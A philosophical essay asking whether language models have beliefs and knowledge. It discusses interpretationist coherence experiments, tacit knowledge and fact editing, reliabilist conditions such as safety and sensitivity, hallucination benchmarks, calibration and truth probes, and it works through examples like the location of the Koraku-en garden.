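The third step assumes that knowledge requires belief. Radford challenges this with the example of a quiz-taker who seems to know when Elizabeth I died without believing it. If this is a genuine case of knowledge without belief, a model could know geography without having any beliefs about it. That would undermine Cappelen and Dever's argument, but also the sceptic's, which relies on the same assumption.

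### "Not needed" and "needed, but present"

Many arguments that language models lack beliefs have the same form: a believer must have a certain feature, such as a body, interests or senses, and models don't have it. Cappelen and Dever have two standard replies, "not needed", which accepts that models lack the feature but holds that a believer can do without it, and "needed, but present", which accepts that a believer must have the feature but holds that models have it.

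Cappelen and Dever use the example of the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that a system cannot make assertions unless others can sanction it for breaking the rules, and that nothing counts as a sanction for a language model because nothing is good or bad for it. Someone who replies that assertion does not need this condition would look for a speaker who makes assertions but whom nobody can sanction. Human beings are the best source of such examples because they vary enormously in their senses, abilities and ways of life. If even one person has beliefs without meeting a supposed requirement for them, Cappelen and Dever think we should be very suspicious of that requirement.

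Cappelen and Dever's method works well against requirements taken one at a time. Blind people have beliefs, and so do people who cannot move or who take no interest in anyone else. But no human example lacks all of these things at once. A sceptic can say that belief requires enough of them, though no particular one. The method does not answer this version of the objection, which is probably what many sceptics have in mind when they say that models are too unlike us.

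One way to argue that a model meets a requirement for belief is to say that it does so in an unfamiliar way. For example, Cappelen and Dever suggest that if a believer must perceive the world, a model may do so indirectly, through training on what people write about what they perceive. The risk is that the requirement would then exclude nothing. Events also affect a newspaper archive through reporters' perceptions and writing, but the archive does not perceive those events.

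The other form turns the sceptic's argument around, as Cappelen and Dever also do when they discuss reference. If answering questions requires beliefs, and ChatGPT plainly answers questions, then ChatGPT has beliefs. It has the same weakness as before, because a sceptic who thinks real answering requires a mind does not agree that anyone has observed ChatGPT answering a question.

The more promising reply to the tool argument is "not needed", meaning that a system can have beliefs without having projects or needs of its own. Humans are unlikely to provide a clear example, because even the most detached person needs food, so the reply has to rely on some general account of belief, such as interpretationism.

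### Platypuses and eggs

If beliefs are supposed to predict behaviour, the behaviour has to be coherent. Fierro and colleagues gave an example of behaviour that seems incoherent. When they questioned the small model Llama-3-8B about platypuses, it said that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs.

They define belief as requiring consistency, meaning that a believer's beliefs do not conflict, and closure, meaning that the believer also believes whatever follows from them. If platypuses are mammals and mammals do not lay eggs, it follows that platypuses do not lay eggs, yet the model generated the claim that they do. It therefore fails a definition of knowledge that requires belief in this demanding sense, but it passes two of their other definitions.

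Whether the answers really conflict depends on how we read the last of them. They cannot all be true if they mean:

- Every platypus is a mammal.
- Platypuses lay eggs.
- No mammal lays eggs.

But "mammals do not lay eggs" is normally what linguists call a generic, a general statement that allows exceptions. People say that birds fly, and they don't take it back when someone mentions penguins. If a zoologist told a class of children that mammals give birth to live young and then showed them a picture of a platypus nest, nobody would conclude that the zoologist has no beliefs about platypuses.

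A fairer test would ask whether any mammal lays eggs, or whether laying eggs proves that an animal is not a mammal. A model that said no mammal lays eggs right after describing platypus eggs would contradict itself, but this would not show that it had no beliefs, because people contradict themselves too. Closure, the requirement that anyone who believes something also believes everything that follows from it, is stricter still. It would mean that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic already believes every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

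Cappelen and Dever use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. They point out that small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet no one doubts that they have thoughts. This is a good warning, but belief still requires some coherence. If a model's answers about platypuses changed with every rewording of the question, it would have no particular belief about them. Researchers can measure how coherent a model is.

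### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder did this in September 2026. They asked whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's responses, could predict its other responses about the same case. They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each:

- **Medicine:** given a patient's details from a US health survey, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- **A social game:** given the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles and try to deceive each other, is a certain player the werewolf?
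- **Social science:** given the description of an experiment, which of two groups had the higher average result?

For each case they collected 16 separate outputs. One was a probability stated as a number, and two were judgments on five-point scales. The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient or vote the player out. Twelve of these came in matched sets that presented the same choice in different words. For example, a model might have to act if the probability is above one third, or accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. If p is the probability of the event, the average gain from the bet is

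2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is positive exactly when p is above one third. A third version says that missing a real case costs twice as much as a false alarm, and this gives the same threshold. An agent that held one degree of belief and simply tried to do best on average would decide the same way in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder call the inferred degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

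logit Pr(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). In plain terms, the stronger the belief, the more likely the model is to say yes, and each decision has its own tipping point and its own sharpness. The stated probability has to centre on z itself. These restrictions are important. With enough freedom in the formulas, a single number could encode any behaviour at all, and the exercise would prove nothing.

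They fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others, predicting a model's decisions from its probability judgments and vice versa. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, whose decisions rose only weakly and noisily with the inferred belief. Strong models' decisions came close to switching from no to yes at a definite level of inferred belief. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

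In a harder version of the test, which left out an entire subject and an entire way of presenting the choice, the formulas still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the strongest models' decisions. Strong models also reported their own degree of belief well. Their answers to the single question "how probable is it?" predicted decisions more than 90% as well as all their other responses combined. Wording affected weaker models more, and they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes to the same choice presented as a threshold. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

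These results favour interpretationism, and they make it hard to maintain that nothing common underlies a strong model's answers. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every figure and still deny that the models believe anything. For example, an ordinary medical risk calculator would pass the kidney test almost perfectly, because it turns a patient's details into one number and compares that number with whatever threshold the doctor chooses. Few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. A language model differs in that it shows the same coherence about patients, werewolves and surveys, and formulas fitted on some subjects carry over to another. More data of the same kind will not settle whether that breadth is enough for belief, because the answer depends on what belief is.

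The experiment also measured degrees of belief, and a degree of 60% falls short of the outright belief that the usual account of knowledge requires. Coherence also differs from accuracy. The formulas predict a model's decisions from its other statements, so a model that was wrong about every patient in a consistent way could score just as well.

If a model invents a court case and then, in fresh conversations, gives the same name and date and builds legal advice on it, interpretationists have a reason to say that it falsely believes the case exists. If it produces a different case each time, they have little reason to say that it believed in any of them. It would have asserted something, in the sense of producing a confident sentence, without believing it.

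### The network, the conversation and the character

So far "the model" has meant several things. Developers train one network, but millions of people can use it at the same time, each in a separate conversation, and it can play a character in any of them. Smolin and Wilder distinguish three possible believers: the network itself, a single instance (the network together with the text of one conversation), and a persona the network adopts. David Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman, and Pierre Beckmann and Butlin have all written about which of these is the believer.

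Smolin and Wilder tested the first two against each other, using the models Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had a model reason about a case five separate times without asking it for a number, then continued each piece of reasoning several times, asking for a probability. The piece of reasoning a continuation started from explained about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. It should have made no difference if beliefs belonged entirely to the network. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning could still help predict decisions that followed another, but responses that followed the same piece generally predicted better.

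The result suggests there may be no single answer. When a network places Koraku-en in Okayama in practically every conversation, it is natural to attribute the belief to the network. When a suspicion that a particular player is the werewolf appears halfway through one chain of reasoning, it belongs more naturally to that conversation. So does the retrieved answer, because opening a document adds its text to one conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If anything then knows the document's contents, it is the instance of the model in that conversation, and it stops knowing them when the conversation ends.

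Personas raise a different problem, which this experiment did not address. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a muddled tour guide, and the guide says that Koraku-en is in Kyoto. If the believer is the network or the conversation, the statement is a performance, like an actor's line. But if the persona is the believer, it has a false belief about the garden, and the same conversation may contain a second believer who could correct it. The ordinary helpful assistant may also be a persona that training has made the default, and then it is unclear whether there is any view that is not performed.

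### Knowledge without full belief

Some researchers avoid the dispute about belief by attributing a weaker kind of knowledge to models. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which a system has if it can succeed at a wide enough range of tasks. They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", in which a person uses an internal model of how things are. Someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can picture how the objects would roll or topple. A translation system, by contrast, might work well by tracking how words correspond across languages, with very little information about the things the words describe.

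Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it said in eight of ten attempts that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. A person who pictured the objects would hardly notice the change. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the two phrases sounded, which works for common wordings and fails for rare ones. One pair of questions to a 2023 model is not much evidence about models in general, but it shows how a correct answer can come from the wrong kind of process.

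Yildirim and Paul also speculate that a model might acquire some worldly knowledge from text. A network is too small to store all its training data, so it has to compress it, and one efficient way to compress descriptions of the world is to represent what they describe. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, whose internal states matched the board. They are careful about generalising from it. That model saw more than a million examples from a tiny world of 64 squares, and ordinary life is not so neatly divided. In one study of colour words, language models' internal representations matched human colour perception only weakly, with a correlation of roughly 0.2. Yildirim and Paul admit that going from text prediction to models of the world takes "a leap of faith". In a letter replying to their proposal, Goddu and colleagues count three such leaps. They also object that psychologists already use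 "instrumental knowledge" for what animals learn from the results of their own actions, which is almost the opposite of prediction.

That objection to the term is fair. A bigger limitation is that language models have instrumental knowledge almost by definition. Nobody disputes that they do many tasks well, and the proposal calls this "knowledge". Instrumental knowledge is closer to knowing how to do something than to knowing that something is true, so the proposal does not answer the sceptic's second premise.

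Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes a more demanding proposal, based on the idea of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies developed in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when nobody has written the rule down, but something inside the system corresponds to it and causes the behaviour. This requires more than behaving as if the system followed the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat", and its correct answers do not show which, if either, it uses. Tacit knowledge still requires less than a program that has the rule written out in a database and looks it up.

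Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs are about something, such as the Eiffel Tower.
2. **Causal systematicity:** a single internal mechanism handles all the inputs that depend on the same fact, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" both lead to "Paris" for the same reason.
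3. **Syntactic structure:** those inputs share some internal feature that sends them to that mechanism.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail the second condition, even if it gave the same answers, and so would Block's machine. This account is therefore a useful addition to interpretationism, because it can distinguish between systems that behave identically.

Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns of activity, with no common part. Budding replies that the patterns don't need to share an identical part. Language models give similar inputs similar vectors, and that may be enough if the vectors then go through the same processing.

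The main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on an early model called GPT-J. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence correctly, then restored one part at a time to see which parts brought back the right answer. The results pointed to certain middle layers. They then altered the weights there so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to differently worded sentences about the tower and mostly did not affect unrelated facts, as we would expect if the model used a common mechanism for all the sentences about the tower.

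Budding rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or damaged the model's recall of other facts. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing elsewhere in the model worked about as well as editing the layers the search had identified, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. GPT-J is also far smaller than current models, and Budding only infers from their better performance that they probably have tacit knowledge too.

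"Tacit knowledge" is a slightly misleading name for what the experiment found. After the edit, the model had the same kind of mechanism as before, but it now produced the falsehood that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and nobody can know something false. A state that guides many different responses and can be either true or false is more like a belief. Budding notes that philosophers have doubted whether tacit states are beliefs, since they may involve no concepts and may work only in narrow circumstances, such as forming sentences. The second doubt has less force for a system that can use the Eiffel Tower's location to plan a route as well as to complete a sentence. So an account designed to do without belief may provide some of the best evidence that models have something like it, at least for facts as simple as where a building is.

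### Beliefs and knowledge in other people

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether fifteen models could recognise other people's beliefs, which is a different ability from having beliefs. They used 13,000 questions built from 500 true statements and 500 false ones. In one question, the user says, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," and asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The answer is yes, but GPT-4o replied that this could not be determined.

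On average, the models confirmed that a user held a belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. They did better, at 80.7%, when the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, so a model may check whether the belief is true when the user has asked only whether they hold it. Suzgun and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may do better.

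The models' mistakes do not show that they lacked beliefs, since a dog can believe that its ball is under the sofa without being able to work out what anyone else believes. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the models had beliefs, because the task needs only a grasp of how people use the words.

The models were also unreliable in applying the rule that knowledge requires truth, especially in questions about whether James knows that Mary knows something.

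## Being right without luck

The sceptic's third premise is that a knower's belief is true, and not by luck. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case, with parties, a year and a ruling, and a real case happens to match all these details. The chatbot's claim is true, but the chatbot doesn't know about the case, just as Gettier's Smith didn't know about the coins in his own pocket. Philosophers have proposed several conditions to rule out this kind of luck, and language models meet some of them much more easily than others.

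### A good thermometer

In 1973 David Armstrong compared a person who knows something without working it out from anything else to a good thermometer. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in a 20-degree room may be working, or it may be stuck at 20 and right by accident. Armstrong held that a true belief is knowledge when a law of nature connects it to the fact, just as a law connects a working thermometer's reading to the temperature. A thermometer knows nothing, so the comparison concerns only what turns a true belief into knowledge.

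Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Clear eyesight and good memory are reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. For a method M,

reliability of M = true claims that M produces / all claims that M produces

Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability and did not require perfection. But even a very reliable method can produce a belief that is true by luck. Someone who predicts that each ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose is right 999,999 times, yet most people would say she doesn't know before the draw that her own ticket will lose.

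Robert Nozick's 1981 account explains why. It asks what the subject would have believed if the claim had been false. Writing p for the claim and B(p) for the subject's believing it, the belief is sensitive if

¬p □→ ¬B(p)

The sign ¬ means "not", and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". To apply the condition, we imagine the situations where p is false that are otherwise most like the real one, and ask whether the subject still believes p by the same method. The lottery player does, because she would have expected to lose even if she held the winning ticket. Nozick added another condition, p □→ B(p), which requires that the subject would still believe p if circumstances were slightly different and p were still true.

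Ernest Sosa argued in 1999 for a different condition, safety, which Duncan Pritchard later developed. A belief is safe if

B(p) □→ p

A belief is safe if, in situations close to the real one, it is true whenever the subject forms it in the same way. This is roughly the contrapositive of sensitivity, which requires that the subject would not hold the belief if it were false. Unlike material conditionals, counterfactuals are not equivalent to their contrapositives, so a belief can be safe without being sensitive. Sosa gives the example of a man who drops a bag down a rubbish chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would believe this even if the bag snagged on the way down, so his belief is not sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag in this chute, so his belief could not easily have been false, and most people would say that he knows.

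### Where the garden might have been

The recalled answer, that Koraku-en is in Okayama, does well on sensitivity if we imagine the garden being built elsewhere, because the answer depends on the garden's location through what people wrote about it. A local lord had the garden built in the late seventeenth century. If he had built it in another town, guidebooks would place it there, the training text would have followed them, and the model would probably name that town.

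A language model's true answer can be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Many texts put Koraku-en in Okayama, so a somewhat different sample of training text or a different random choice of tokens would hardly change a model's answer about where the garden is. But a weak model might complete any sentence containing "Korakuen" with the city that appears most often near that name. Its answer "Okayama" would be true but not safe, because the same method would also put Koishikawa Korakuen, an old garden in Tokyo, in Okayama.

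The fabricated answer is false, so it is not knowledge, whatever we decide about luck. The invented case that happens to exist is a better test of whether luck matters. If no court had decided it, the model would have written the same words, so the claim is not sensitive. A slightly different random choice early in the name would almost certainly have produced a case that does not exist, so the claim is not safe. Inventing citations is also an unreliable method, because very few of them turn out to be real.

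### Facts that change after training

Text cannot carry information about what happened after it was written. On October 28, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led its overall index of model ability. A hypothetical model whose training text ended the next day would correctly name Carbon if someone asked it on October 30 which model led the index. It would have given the same answer if a rival had overtaken Carbon that morning, so its answer is true but not sensitive. By November 17, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The hypothetical model would still name Carbon, now incorrectly, because its weights had not changed.

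That answer was also unsafe from the start, because the leader of such an index changes every few weeks. "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" is more like the bag in the chute. If the Japanese government had moved the capital yesterday, a model without search would still output "Tokyo", but governments rarely move capitals, so the answer could not easily have been false.

People are in the same position. A hiker who has been out of contact for a month still knows the capital of Japan, even though she would not have heard if it had changed. She does not know which model leads the index. If knowledge required sensitivity to every recent change, people would know very little about anything they were not watching. This is one reason many philosophers prefer safety to sensitivity. A model that opens the current index page before answering has less of a problem, since its answer changes when the page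 does.

### Theorems and neighbouring claims

Sensitivity cannot distinguish mathematical knowledge from a lucky guess. The number 1,009 is prime in every possible situation. On the standard logic of "would", any conditional that starts from an impossibility is true, so every belief that 1,009 is prime counts as sensitive, even a wild guess. Nozick saw this and relied on his companion condition for such truths.

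The simple version of safety has the same defect, because a theorem is true in every situation. To remedy this, Pritchard evaluates the method instead of the single claim, asking whether it could easily have led to a false belief about something similar. Suppose a model calls a number prime whenever it is odd, does not end in 5 and is not divisible by 3. It is right about 1,009 but would be wrong about 1,007, which is 19 × 53. Its answer about 1,009 is therefore unsafe, even though it could not have been false.

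The proved answer passes this stricter test. If the model had tried to prove that 1,007 is prime, the proof checker would have rejected every attempt, because each would contain an invalid step. The model and the checker deserve the credit together, because without the checker the same model might write an equally confident proof that contains a mistake.

### Reliable at what?

To measure reliability, we have to say which method produced a claim, but any answer belongs to many methods at once. When a model says Koraku-en is in Okayama, it is answering a question, answering a question about Japanese gardens, and perhaps answering with confidence. Each of these methods may produce a different share of true claims. If we describe the method so narrowly that it covers only this answer, its reliability is 100% if the answer is true and 0% if it is false, so reliability adds nothing to truth. Philosophers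 call this the generality problem. Goldman recognised it, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to choose which description to use.

Tests of language models run into it immediately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields, on which a model may decline to answer. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" as

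H = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it held back. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, as Artificial Analysis reported, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

Goldman's question is a different one: of the answers a model does give, how many are true? If A is the share of all questions answered correctly, and we ignore partial answers,

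reliability = A / (A + H(1 − A))

The results depend on A, so each row of the table below assumes a value for it. The figures in the first column are illustrative, not test results.

| Right answers per 100 questions (assumed) | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Share of the answers given that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 29.5 | 63% |
| 50 | 4% | 2 | 96% |
| 80 | 59% | 11.8 | 87% |
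| 5 | 8% | 7.6 | 40% |

With 50 right answers, the method of answering questions of this kind is not very reliable at a hallucination rate of 59%, but it is highly reliable at 4%. A model with the 59% rate does much better if it gets more questions right, as the third row shows. This is realistic, because the most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly. The last row uses the 8% rate that Artificial Analysis lists for LFM3-1.7B, a small model. If such a model got only five questions in a hundred right, most of its answers would be false despite its low hallucination rate.

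The results also depend on the date. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models got more questions right than wrong. In the spring of 2026, the lowest hallucination rate it listed was 17% and the highest accuracy was 57%. The figures of 4% and 79% came after an October revision that removed questions the models found too easy. "Language models are unreliable" fairly described most of them in 2025, but the claim is now too broad to be worth testing.

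Philosophers have suggested two ways to choose the method. One is to use the process that actually produced the belief, as psychologists might identify it. For a language model, this would mean looking inside the network to see whether it handles a famous garden and an obscure one differently. The other, which Mark Heller defended in 1995, is to choose the method according to the purpose of the question. A tourist cares about the kinds of answer she can recognise. She can see that the question is about a garden and that the reply sounds sure, but not how often the garden appeared in the training text. A method identified inside the network may be reliable but of little use to her if she cannot tell when the model is using it.

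### Right again, and right about the next one

Safety is harder to measure because nobody can inspect possible situations, but testers can repeat a question and ask close variants of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) did this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in 136 families, each with a first version and three variants that changed names, order or layout but needed the same skill. Each of 18 models answered each question six times, without search or other tools.

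The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would be right on all sixteen tries at a family of questions, four per question. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve at least one question in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

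If a model were right 97% of the time and its failures were independent, it would be right on all sixteen tries only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual figure was 86% because the failures were concentrated in certain questions. The best models were right almost every time on most families, and usually or always wrong on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

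Safety applies to claims one at a time, so this pattern undermines fewer of a model's claims than a little unreliability spread across all of them would. But it is hard to predict where a model will fail from its successes on similar questions. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family of questions, it usually failed only one of the four. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together drew only 11, so testing a model on those three would have given good reason to trust it on the fourth.

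Pritchard's version of safety applies closely to some of the errors Kelly and colleagues describe. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known form of a puzzle when an important detail had been changed. A model that recites the textbook answer to a riddle is right when the user asks the textbook version. If the same method gives the same answer to an altered version, the earlier success was partly luck, because it depended on which version the user happened to ask.

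The exam is only a rough guide to the safety of factual answers. The researchers kept questions that had made at least one model fail, so models are probably steadier on everyday questions than the results suggest. More than half of the questions involve images, and misperceived images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only questions, the nine best models answered every question in a family correctly 83% to 97% of the time. Hardly any of the questions ask for a fact such as the location of a garden.

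People's answers were not perfectly safe either. Individual human testers were right 91% of the time on the first versions of the final exam questions. Nobody asked them to repeat the task or try the variants. In the larger pool that the exam came from, one question was about an event that never happened, and three out of four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

The generality problem also comes up again in the exam. Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen tries right in 97.5% of the families on mathematics and rule-following when it reasoned at length before each answer, compared with 55.1% when it reasoned little. The weights were the same in both cases, so "Gemini 4 Carbon's answers" is too coarse a description of the method.

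### Is there a difference inside the model?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, would not accept good scores as evidence of knowledge. They describe text generation as a walk across a network of tokens, in which the model picks each step partly at random according to learned probabilities. They argue that this process has "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations", since both come from the same probability distribution. In their view, an answer is true when the probabilities happen to match the facts, and a larger model has more refined probabilities but no better connection to truth. If they are right, the recalled answer is much closer to the lucky court case than it seems.

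They are right that the same procedure produces true and false sentences, but it need not run the same way on every question. A thermometer obeys the same physics at every temperature, which is why its reading varies with the temperature. A model's computation could also differ between a name that appeared in thousands of documents and one that someone has just made up. "Happen to coincide" is misleading about Koraku-en too, since the model's probabilities depend on what the guidebooks say, and what the guidebooks say depends on the facts.

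Researchers can also test this claim. If nothing inside a model differs between true and false answers, then no measurement of the model alone should predict which answers are true.

Refusals are a simple example. If a model would get 50 of 100 questions right and declines 96 of them at random, it is left with about two right answers and two wrong ones, the same ratio as before. To remove mainly wrong answers, it has to decline mainly the questions it would get wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to do this better than its GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra without a loss of accuracy. Some of the gain could have come from Astra's having more facts to recall, but indiscriminate caution would have removed right answers as well.

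### Confidence and accuracy

A finer measurement uses confidence. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(claim is true | confidence = c) = c

so that claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. The confidence can be a number that the model states, or testers can ask a question many times and count how often each answer comes up. In 2025 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues did the latter, treating differently worded answers with the same meaning as one. They found that base models were remarkably well calibrated on open-ended questions. If such a model gave the same answer in eight runs out of ten, that answer was correct about 80% of the time.

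This is strong evidence against the idea that true and false continuations look alike inside the model. The distribution the model samples from differs between the two. When the model has learned a fact well, the probability concentrates on one answer, and when the fact is obscure, it spreads over several.

Later training can damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from feedback did so in the models they tested, as did having the models reason step by step before answering. The confidence that models state in words can be much worse calibrated. In results published in January 2026 for 2,500 very hard academic questions, most models had calibration errors above 70%, meaning they typically gave wrong answers while expressing near certainty. Models of the time failed most of these questions, so this is close to a worst case. The damage also does not seem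 to be permanent. Ordinary training often rewards a confident guess, but Mehul Damani and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model rewarded for accurate confidence as well as correct answers became better calibrated without becoming less accurate.

Good calibration does not make a claim knowledge. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but never knows how the coin will land. But calibration can help sort answers. If a model's high confidence goes with high accuracy, then answering only when confident is a more reliable method than always answering, and users or software that can see the confidence can accept only the confident answers.

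### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have also looked for the difference in a model's internal activity. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers a question. When a user asks a question, internal features that lead to a reply such as "I don't know" are active by default. If the question contains a well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin did not trigger this suppression, and the model declined to say which sport he played. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for known answers, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

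Javier Ferrando and colleagues had found something similar in Google's Gemma models. Certain patterns of activity indicated whether the model had information about a player, a film, a city or a song. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about famous people or invent details about people who do not exist. In both studies, changing the internal signal changed the answers, so the signal helped produce them.

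Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that this kind of internal difference exists. The difference also gives reliabilists some help with the generality problem, because "recalling something about a familiar name" now describes a process in the network and is not just a label that a philosopher picked.

But the signal concerns familiarity, and a name can be familiar when the requested fact is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. They attribute this to the model recognising his name, which suppressed the "I don't know" reply even though the model could not recall any of his papers. A model could invent court cases in the same way, when a question mentions a familiar court or area of law but the model has no suitable case to recall.

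### Looking for truth itself

More ambitiously, researchers hope to find an internal signal for truth in models. They look for it with a probe, a small program trained to sort statements into true and false using only the model's internal activity. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that in models of the Llama family, the internal activity for simple statements such as "The city of Okayama is in Japan" separated clearly into true and false along a single direction. A probe trained on one topic often worked on others. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activity along that direction, a model treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

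Other probes have failed when the statements changed form. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two earlier methods and found that probes which did well on plain statements did badly on their negations, such as "Okayama is not in China". A probe that fails this way has probably picked up something that only correlates with truth in the statements it was trained on, such as whether the words commonly occur together. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found a partial explanation. Models seem to have one direction for truth in general and another that reverses for negated statements, and a probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two. Probes trained on both kinds of statement did much better.

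A probe that works on short textbook sentences may not work on a model's own answers. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in what models wrote and found that much of the useful information was in the exact words of the answer, such as "Okayama", rather than at the end of the sentence. Yet a probe trained on one kind of task often failed on another. They concluded that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to particular skills, rather than one universal signal. Sometimes a model's internal activity indicated the right answer while the model kept producing a wrong one.

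The evidence most favourable to Quattrociocchi and colleagues comes from a 2025 study by Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues, which separated two kinds of false answer. In the first, the model has little information about the subject and produces an answer unconnected with it. A probe can detect these answers because the model's internal activity differs from that behind a true answer. In the second, the model draws on real associations that lead to a wrong answer. For example, it might give the city where a politician made his career as his birthplace. The model recalled these false answers by the same process as true ones, and the researchers could not tell the two apart from its internal activity. They argue that the signals indicate whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

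If they are right, the claim that nothing inside a model separates true from false is too strong, but a narrower version holds. Models differ internally between recalling and making things up, and most of what they recall about well-documented subjects is true. That is enough to distinguish typical recalled answers from typical fabricated ones, and it makes the recalled ones depend much less on luck. But it doesn't help where the training text is consistently wrong. If most guidebooks had copied the same mistake about which city Koraku-en is in, the model would recall the wrong city as smoothly as it now recalls Okayama, and a person who had read those guidebooks would make the mistake just as confidently.

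## Evidence and reasons behind an answer

The sceptic's fourth premise is that a knower has reasons for what it believes. A language model may use a process that is right nearly every time to recall that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama, but that does not give the model a reason for its answer. Reliabilists reject the premise because they think a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. Their opponents reply with hypothetical cases of people who are reliably right but have no idea why.

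### Norman and Mr Truetemp

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. He has no other information about where the president is, and BonJour concluded that Norman does not know that the president is there. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, quotes a later version in which the clairvoyant is called Amanda. BonJour says that, as far as Amanda can tell, her beliefs are no better than "a stray hunch".

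Keith Lehrer's 1990 story describes a situation closer to a machine's. A surgeon secretly implants an accurate thermometer in the head of a Mr Truetemp, along with a device that makes him think of whatever temperature it records. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks them. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp surely does not know this.

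When the model answers from memory without tools, it has no document to point to, so its answer is much like one of Truetemp's thoughts. If Truetemp lacks knowledge because he cannot say where his thoughts come from, the model seems to lack it too.

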